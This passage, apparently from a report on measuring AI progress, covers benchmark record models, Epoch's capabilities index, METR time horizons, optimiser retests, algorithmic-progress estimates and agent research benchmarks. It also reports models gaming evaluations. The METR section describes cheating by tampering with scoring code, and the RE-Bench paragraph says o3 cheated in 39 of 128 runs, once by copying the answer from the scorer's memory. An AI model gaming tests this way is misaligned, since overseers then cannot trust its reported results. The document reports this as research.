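where β is negative. The constants differ between games, but the method assumes that they come from a common distribution, so it can use other games to make a forecast for one with few records. Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and predicted the size of the later gains. The mean absolute error was 0.59%, against 0.77% for a forecast of no improvement. They also added a simple model of when records fall and forecast each record eight weeks ahead, with an error of 3.17% against 3.99%.

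They then analysed 435 machine learning benchmarks, with 1,552 improvements up to November 2021. Because an error rate p must lie between 0 and 100%, they measured gains as reductions in its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). The typical gain from the t-th improvement was e^(−1.545) · t^(−0.573). A typical first improvement would cut an error rate of 50% to 44.7%, and a typical tenth improvement would cut one of 20% to only 19.1%.

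To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted its size. The error was 16.9%, against 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement, which was easy to beat because they already knew that a new record had followed. A model in which gains decay exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%, so the data can't show exactly how returns diminish.

The exponent β affects the long-run forecast. If it is below −1, the gains add up to a finite total and progress stops at some floor, whereas if it is above −1, the error rate eventually approaches zero. The estimate for speedrunning was −0.93, just above this threshold, and the estimate for machine learning was well above it. Erdil and Sevilla took this as weak evidence that benchmarks were far from saturation, though they expected progress to slow as error rates neared a floor. They also estimated that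 a gain ten times the recent size should occur about once in 50 improvements. For machine learning, however, they forecast only the size of the next gain, not its date.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch's index joins many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that the model's score will be

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

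A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. Suppose two models have capabilities of 130 and 145, and every test has a slope of 0.15. On a test with a difficulty of 120, they score 82% and 98%. On one with a difficulty of 160, they score 1% and 10%. A test with a difficulty of 140 separates them much better, with scores of 18% and 68%. As easy tests saturate, harder ones replace them. Models scored on both kinds put the tests on the same scale, so the scale can cover many years even though no single test does.

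Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8 on Epoch's capabilities index, and o1, released in December 2024, a score of 142.3. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, and its later data give a rate of 14. So progress on the index sped up once, then stayed fairly steady for more than two years.

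Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. Without such a scale, whether progress appears exponential or stalled depends on the choice of units.

The units of Epoch's index come from an assumed S-shaped curve, which flawed tests don't follow. If a sixth of a test's questions reject correct answers, the best models may never score above about 84%. With a slope of 0.15, the formula would convert that score to a capability 11 points above the test's difficulty, even if the true gap were 30. Other benchmarks can correct the estimate, but only if they have fewer errors or different ones.

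One defence of the index is that it tracks quantities with natural units. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which is close to what METR has measured directly. This agreement is some evidence that the index isn't just an artefact of its formula. It is weaker evidence about useful work, because both measures rely mainly on tasks with a definite right answer.

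### METR's time horizon

METR measures tasks in human working time. It pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Then it runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

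GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a k of about 0.8. It should complete an eight-hour task about a quarter of the time, according to this curve. Success is less random than the formula suggests. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

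The method depends on human time being a good guide to how hard a task is for AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) supports this, finding that models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes and rarely on those that took more than four hours. But the same proportional increase in human time does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

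*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1. Most of that tenfold rise falls in the flat region, so it may have needed only a modest gain in ability. Later gains fell outside that region, so the acceleration since then may be larger than the raw horizons suggest. However, the flat region may be a quirk of the particular tasks.

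METR's original doubling time of seven months soon looked too long. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR's revised task suite of January 2026 gave 89 days for the period since 2024. Some of this change came from changes to the tasks. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and acknowledged that the trend was sensitive to the mix of tasks. People had been timed completing only five of the 31, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

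By then the suite was running out of difficult tasks. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR researcher. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. That is more than a year of progress even if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

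Cheating matters most near this limit. A model may pass a task by tampering with the scoring code or by finding the answer somewhere it shouldn't look. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. Suppose a model passes 55% of its runs on 16-hour tasks and cheats in a fifth of those passes. With GPT-5's value of k, its horizon would be about 20 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as successes, 16 if it left them out, and 12 if it counted them as failures. Leaving them out assumes that the model, had it not cheated, would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which seems generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

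In November 2026, METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If that report is correct, the exponential trend continued after the change of suite.

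### How the forecasts turned out

For several years, forecasters have predicted when models would reach these scores. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) checked professional forecasters' predictions for MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with yearly and monthly predictions leading up to superintelligence. In *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread started by tdo (2025), readers compared some of these predictions with the results. The METR researcher whose post discusses Opus 4.6 made her own forecasts for 2026 in January of that year.

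| Measure and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (professional forecasters) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 75% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 4 hours | 4 hours, in early 2026 |
| 50% time horizon, September 2026 (METR's seven-month trend) | 6 hours | about 40 hours |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 (METR researcher) | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November |

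The fourth forecast starts from a horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. METR's trend fitted the previous six years well, but within 18 months its extrapolation was too low by a factor of six or seven. The METR researcher knew about the faster pace, and her forecast was still too cautious. A rise from 5 hours to 24 over the year would have required a doubling about every five months. By February she considered her forecast "much too conservative".

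*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post on the revised suite, noted that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. The slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, but it could still come by the end of 2027, as predicted.

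*AI 2027* forecast faster progress than occurred, at least at first. Its developers later graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 64% at its release to 85%, and models made roughly half that gain. The miss is harder to interpret because a model could get only 84% from the sound problems alone. After GPT-5's release, one reader in the forum thread thought its 25-minute horizon was strong evidence against the scenario's curve and couldn't see how any model would reach eight times that length in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached a four-hour horizon only a few months later than the scenario had forecast.

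These forecasts misjudged the rate of improvement in both directions, and the larger errors were underestimates. A forecaster can correct such errors by checking the trend often, but each correction can move the forecast by years. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his forecast of an intelligence explosion later, but after METR's report on Anthropic he wrote that it would happen "in 2027 after all" (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks there is less than a 50% chance that AI systems will be able to automate all AI research in 2027, and warns against treating that year as the baseline.

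A forecast can also predict a score correctly but misinterpret it. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2026 AI systems would complete software tasks that take people months. From results OpenAI and Google have published on their own research tasks, Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He finds that the task lengths extrapolated from the capability index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and that those in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long.

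Part of this gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR's testers see each task for the first time, whereas an OpenAI researcher knows the code and the project. Naam accepts that this could explain up to a factor of ten, which would leave a factor of three or four. The rest probably reflects the tasks. METR's have clear goals and automatic scoring, and almost none involves working with other people or carries a penalty for mistakes. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin also objects that METR timed too few people and chose them from a narrow group.

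Witkin's conclusion goes too far if the horizon on real work grows at a similar rate from a lower starting point. A constant 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so it would push back a forecast date by 18 months at the recent pace and by about three years at METR's original one. The growth rate on real work therefore matters more than today's gap.

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's agents have kept up with METR's trend. Naam finds that their 80% horizon on real tasks (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Progress on longer tasks looks faster. The agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour tasks without help in March and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research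 tasks*. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. But researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and the mix may have changed.

METR's new suite includes some tasks that can't be scored automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. If models turned out to improve on such tasks as fast as they do on coding, the time horizon would be a much better guide to the automation of research, but one round of results isn't enough to measure a rate of improvement.

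The chart has also become a target for AI companies. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how they have competed for the longest horizon and how closely investors follow the results. Training for long, checkable software tasks could raise the horizon faster than it raises other abilities. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which makes it harder to train on the answers, but companies can still train on similar tasks.

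### Rising scores and rising inputs

A capability index that rises by about the same amount each year is consistent with the optimisation model, in which researchers search for improvements and find them at a regular rate, and the gains carry over to dozens of tests. But AI companies were also using far more compute, money and staff each year, so we can't tell from the index alone whether the gains came from a productive search or a rapidly growing one.

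Estimates from Cunningham and colleagues show roughly how much this matters. If tripling either training compute or software efficiency adds about 7 points to Epoch's index, the yearly tripling of efficiency accounts for about half of the 15-point annual gain. The other 8 points would require training compute to grow about 3.5-fold a year. The efficiency gains also depended on growing research inputs, which rose about as fast as efficiency.

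If companies kept training compute and research effort at today's level, the index would rise by 4.7 points in the first year, 2.7 in the second and 1.9 in the third. This assumes that efficiency is proportional to all the research effort so far (an r of 1, with no duplicated work). The past trend would look equally straight whether or not this slowdown followed. A forecaster who extends it is therefore assuming that budgets will keep growing, or that AI labour will replace the growth in human effort and compute.

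In data on individual records, the time between records stayed roughly constant or grew slowly. This also rules out the simplest version of the search, in which researchers draw ideas at random from a fixed pool, at a constant rate, and keep the best. If 10% of the pool would beat the current record, beating it takes 10 draws on average. Typically, about 5% of the pool would beat the new record, so the next one takes about 20. Erdil and Sevilla prove that the number of draws needed grows in the long run by a factor of e, about 2.7, with each record. At that rate, the wait after ten more records would be about 22,000 times as long.

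Researchers may have avoided those long waits by making exponentially more attempts, or by building each attempt on the last success. The economist Charles Jones suggested a third way, in which each discovery can combine with all the earlier ones, so N ideas give 2^N combinations to try. Erdil and Sevilla doubt that this explains much, because someone who can choose both the pool and the number of draws can fit a model to any series of records. The same objection applies to using the steady index as evidence for optimisation. To predict what automated research would do, a defender of the model has to specify in advance how the number and quality of attempts will change.

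The recent acceleration raises the same problem. Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that much of the speed-up apparently came from companies increasing their budgets and other inputs more quickly, but don't determine how much AI contributed.

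## Retests of published method improvements

A retest can show more directly than a capability index whether researchers have found better methods. In a retest, researchers train models with and without a method reported as an improvement, under equal conditions, and check whether the gain remains. If research works as a search over a proxy metric, most of the gains it finds should persist with equal tuning, new test data and larger models.

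### What a fair retest requires

Suppose a team claims that its new optimiser reaches the same loss as the usual one with half the training text. (An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors on each batch of text into changes to its parameters.) To check this, a second team has to give both optimisers the same model, data and compute, and tune both equally well, because the best learning rate for one can be poor for the other. Inventors know their own method well but may copy the baseline's settings from an older paper, which makes the baseline look worse than it is.

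The team then has to repeat the comparison from several random starting points, or seeds. Suppose the final loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the new optimiser really lowers it by 0.005. In a single pair of runs, the worse optimiser will come out ahead about 19% of the time. Averaging over five seeds for each optimiser cuts this to about 2%. Finally, the team should compare the optimisers on models of several sizes, and only at the end of training, since a method that leads early on can finish behind.

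### Retests from 2019 to 2021

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a program can find more pictures of the same bird or product. Papers in this field had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that some of these papers had given the new method a stronger network than the old one, or had tuned it on the test data. When they gave every method the same network and equal tuning, the improvements over the years were marginal at best.

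Narang and colleagues at Google reached a similar result for the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They rebuilt many published modifications in one codebase, and most did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that helped were mostly small changes or were first developed in that codebase. But the team used mostly the same training settings for every variant, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

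A retest of image classifiers was more favourable to the optimisation model. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested published models on the new images described earlier. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet set and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 set, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Each point of improvement on the old test typically corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Years of competition on one test set had therefore produced models that were better at the task itself.

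These results are compatible because the two teams tested different things. Recht's team tested finished models, which may have improved because of larger networks or better training as well as each paper's main idea. Musgrave's team isolated the main idea and found that it contributed little. A field can therefore make real progress on its proxy metric while its researchers credit the wrong changes. An automated search could also credit the wrong changes if it compared each new method with a poorly tuned baseline.

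### Optimisers for language models

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) did a much more thorough retest in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They compared ten newer optimisers with AdamW, the long-standing default, on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of training text ranged from Hoffmann's 20 tokens per parameter to eight times as much, with a few runs at 16 times.

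For each optimiser, they changed one setting at a time, tried a grid of values and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change met that threshold, and did so for six combinations of model size and amount of data. In six more combinations, they retuned only the settings whose best values change with scale. A full search would have taken too much compute for most of the largest models, so they extrapolated the settings with a fitted formula. A full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the formula's settings.

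Wen and colleagues expressed gains as speed-ups. They fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size and used it to work out how many tokens AdamW would need to match the new optimiser's loss. If the new optimiser reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speed-up is 1.4 times.

Papers on new optimisers had claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 3 times, most often 2. The best speed-up in the retest was 1.4 times, for the smallest model. It fell to about 1.3 times for the middle sizes and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a speed-up of 1.1 times in the longest run at that size lowers the loss by only about 0.005. The speed-up made no visible difference on ten standard benchmarks, where the average score was 67.2% with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon, one of the best new optimisers. By extrapolation, Muon would do slightly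 worse than AdamW on a model of 7 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

Much of the difference from the published figures came from weak baselines. Several papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, and tuning it alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. An optimiser no better than AdamW could therefore have appeared to double the speed of training. Using the same settings for both optimisers doesn't make the comparison fair, because the best settings can differ. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, worked best at about 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Soap's developers had tuned the baseline for their new optimiser separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to the retest's result.

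The new optimisers may still help frontier models, even though their advantage declined with model size. Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, used a variant of Muon. The gains from optimisers such as Muon and Soap also grew with the amount of training text, and developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A concurrent retest by Semenov and others ranked the optimisers differently, with Muon behind two variants of AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Semenov's most carefully tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen's used at least 400,000. The best optimiser may therefore depend on a laboratory's hardware, which limits how large a batch it can process efficiently.

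This retest weakens the claim that published gains on a small proxy add up to progress at the frontier. But it shows that tuning one number in a standard recipe can improve results more than a new algorithm does. Finding that number is a well-specified task, so AI systems should be good at it. The gain would come only once, because after the baseline is well tuned, tuning it further would help little.

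### Estimates of total progress

Retesting every published method would take too long, so researchers also estimate *algorithmic progress* as a whole, meaning the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated that matching AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than it had originally, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* instead fitted a statistical model to about a hundred computer vision models and estimated a doubling time of nine months.

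*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the second approach to text. It starts from a scaling law but replaces a model's real size N and data D with effective values that grow with its release date t, in years:

L = E + A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β.

If g and h are positive, a newer model gets the same loss from fewer parameters and less text. The compute needed for a fixed loss then falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year. From more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023, *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that this compute had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of nearly 3 a year. Later estimates use benchmark scores and are higher:

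| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on two text collections | 3 times (95% interval 1.5 to 64, after an update to the data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Index built from 38 benchmarks | 6 times (2 to 50, across model families); 10 or 20 with other methods |
| MIRI | Index of benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis | 16 or 60 times |

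The second row comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind Epoch's capability index. The third comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level of capability, the MIRI paper identifies the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level, and draws a line through them. The median slope implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average with subjective weights gives a factor of 60. The paper's estimate for the following year is nevertheless a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

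The higher estimates measure how quickly developers can catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. They can do this with little compute through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so this looks like a gain in efficiency of more than 30 times, but distillation would not have helped anyone build BERT itself. The later estimates also cover models trained to reason before answering, and newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks.

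With only a few models at each performance level, a line fitted to them can also be absurdly steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and perhaps a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 240 million in a year.

Statistical models make better use of sparse data but need stronger assumptions. The one above assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the best methods also had the most compute, the model could attribute the effect of one to the other. Economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate far too high or too low. Similar estimates can also mislead when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three figures that imply halving times of six to eight months, and points out that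 two refer to the cost of training a model and the other to the cost of running it.

Ho, the lead author of the first two estimates in the table, now guesses that efficiency grows around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. But he finds such rates hard to reconcile with the changes researchers have made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have broadly similar designs, yet at 10 times a year DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient.

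### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to trace the gains to particular inventions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that the estimate of nearly 3 times a year amounts to 22,000-fold progress between 2012 and 2023. They first ran ablations, removing or replacing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach a fixed validation loss. Most components, such as newer ways of encoding word order, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

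The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older LSTM, when the measured figure was 7.9. Including published estimates for improvements that the team did not test, such as better data and activating only part of a network for each token, raised the total efficiency gain to about 76-fold. At this small scale, known inventions therefore left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

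Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. A transformer without the later improvements got better with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those improvements multiplied efficiency by a roughly constant factor. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

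Extrapolated to the compute of a notable model in 2023, the efficiency gains are 352 times from switching from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 times from replacing Kaplan's split between model size and data with Hoffmann's, and about 2.6 times from everything else. Their product is roughly 3,400 (3,360 before rounding), which is 11.7 of the 14.4 doublings in the 22,000-fold estimate. The first two changes, which both help large models more than small ones, account for 10.4 of those 11.7 doublings.

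Measured progress can therefore continue without new inventions. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1 times a year. By the paper's figures, a series of transformers trained with budgets growing at that rate would gain about 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs. Compared with a plain transformer trained with the same compute, the same series would have a constant twofold advantage and show no progress. A forecast that extends the 63% trend depends partly on budgets continuing to grow.

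These conclusions extrapolate from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 operations to a forecast for about 10^22. A yearly gain of 63% implies that the transformer's advantage grows roughly as the cube root of compute. If that exponent were 25% higher or lower, the extrapolated gain would change by a factor of nearly 3. In the paper's sensitivity tests, the two changes still account for most of the explained doublings under such variations. A fairer baseline might also narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could reduce the measured difference.

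### How much of the progress is better data

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include everything that more compute can't explain, such as better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data is the largest part. He compares Qwen3 with Llama 2, an older model with a nearly identical design and much worse results. In his view, Qwen3 did better mainly because its developers trained it on more text, much of it synthetic mathematics, code and questions like those in the benchmarks. He bases this on experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

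In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models from scratch with combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered scrape of the web. They chose the best model size for each combination and compute budget, tuned the learning rates, and used at least three seeds for the scaling curves. Models trained on different text are hard to compare by loss, so Patel and Han compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

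At the largest budget, 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The joint gain was again smaller than the product of these two factors, which is 44. Patel and Han measured it at 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years.

How much of the improvement is attributed to data and how much to recipes depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older Reddit pages, probably because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Programming tests might reverse that order. The NeoX recipe also scored below GPT-2 at the largest budget, despite a lower loss on unseen text.

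The experiment also used small models, which may benefit more from careful filtering because they have less capacity for useless text. A frontier developer that filtered too strictly would run out of text and have to repeat it many times. Patel and Han also say that the main value of better recipes has been to make very large training runs possible, which small runs can't show. Their result is compatible with the large gain from transformers that Gundlach and colleagues reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, because every recipe Patel and Han tested already used a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues held the training data fixed, so they could not measure gains from improving it.

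A large contribution from data is not in itself evidence against automated research. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that AI systems could find many improvements to data by training models on different text and comparing the results. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* is less optimistic. It describes how a small set of synthetic instructions unexpectedly improved the Tülu 3 model's mathematics, and treats this as a lucky find that nobody could have reached by optimising a score. It also says laboratories pay for training data that looks almost identical to popular benchmarks, which can inflate scores on those benchmarks.

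New data can also be slow to produce. Companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and Millidge thinks covering every human skill this way would be extremely slow and expensive. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such limits would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

### Searches on small models

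If gains change with scale, a search that ranks methods on small models can make two opposite mistakes. It can adopt a method whose advantage later disappears, as happened to most of the advantage of the new optimisers, or reject one that would have become valuable. In an invented example, method X multiplies efficiency by 1.4 in the smallest trial but loses ground as compute grows, at about the rate seen for the optimisers. Method Y starts out worse than the baseline and improves:

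| Compute, relative to the smallest trial | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 2.01 |

A search that uses only the smallest trial keeps X and drops Y, but at 10,000 times the compute, X is worse than the baseline and Y is twice as efficient. Both mistakes seem to occur in practice. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI also suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

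Trials at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute would show Y overtaking X. But they would use 111 units per method instead of one, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of experiment compute could test fewer than a hundredth as many ideas. Screening ideas at the smallest size first would save most of that compute, but it would eliminate Y.

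## Experiments with automated machine learning research

Researchers began automating the screening of ideas on small models about ten years ago, before language models could write useful code. People fixed the score, the training method and the list of possible designs in the earliest experiments, while the most recent ones have given AI agents little more than a question and a budget.

### Neural architecture search

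In *neural architecture search*, a program tries many network structures and keeps the one with the best score. Zoph and Le at Google published the best-known early version in 2016. A controller network proposed designs, the system trained each one on CIFAR-10 images, and the design's accuracy on held-out images became the controller's reward. The search trained 12,800 designs, using 800 GPUs at once. The best design had an error rate of 3.65%, close to that of the best human-designed networks. A follow-up used CIFAR-10 as a proxy for ImageNet, a harder task that needs more compute. It searched for a small building block on CIFAR-10 and stacked copies of it into a larger network, which beat the best human design on ImageNet by 1.2 percentage points.

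*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested whether good results in architecture search were due to the sophisticated search methods. Li and Talwalkar drew designs at random from the same set that the search methods chose from, trained them briefly, dropped the worst and continued training the rest. This did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on both an image test and a text test. A second version, in which all the candidates shared one set of parameters to save training time, gave the best result that any architecture search had achieved on the text test. They also found that papers in the field seldom included enough code and detail to reproduce their results exactly.

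If random choice does nearly as well as a trained controller, most of the performance comes from the lists of building blocks they choose from. People had filled these lists with blocks that already worked, so even an average combination was good. The lists held convolutional and recurrent blocks, and searching them could not have produced the transformer, which other Google researchers introduced in 2017.

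### Agents with a score to improve

A language-model agent writes its own code, so people don't have to list the possible designs, but they still choose how it is scored. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen evaluations and demonstrations of this kind.

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, tests AI agents on seven research-engineering problems, such as making a training script run faster. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts, but the experts gained more from extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours, spread over several attempts. Later models gamed the scores. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs,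 in one case by finding the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returning it as its own.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible, allows a comparison with human progress over a longer period. Contributors cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under a minute and a half in March 2026. The contest also produced the optimiser Muon, which Kimi K2's developers later adopted. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned 19 of the records into tasks. Each agent received the previous record's code and had to reproduce the next improvement, sometimes with a detailed description of it. The agents struggled even with the description. According to *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the best of them recovered only 46% of the human speed-up when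 given hints.

A year later, agents beat a human record. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Codex and Claude Code worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimiser and a few related settings. In about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of GPU time, they reduced the number of steps to 2,930, which is 2% below the human record of 2,990.

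The company then ran a larger comparison of 18 models over 153 runs. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that each run used eight H200 GPUs and lasted up to eight days. The unimproved program needed 3,290 steps, and the claimed human record was by then 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the best result as 2,726 steps, by Claude Fable 5, which closed 81.7% of the gap to the claimed record. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%. Fable 5 cut 280 steps in the first day, reaching 3,010, and another 284 over the following week, so it made better use of extra time than the agents in RE-Bench had.

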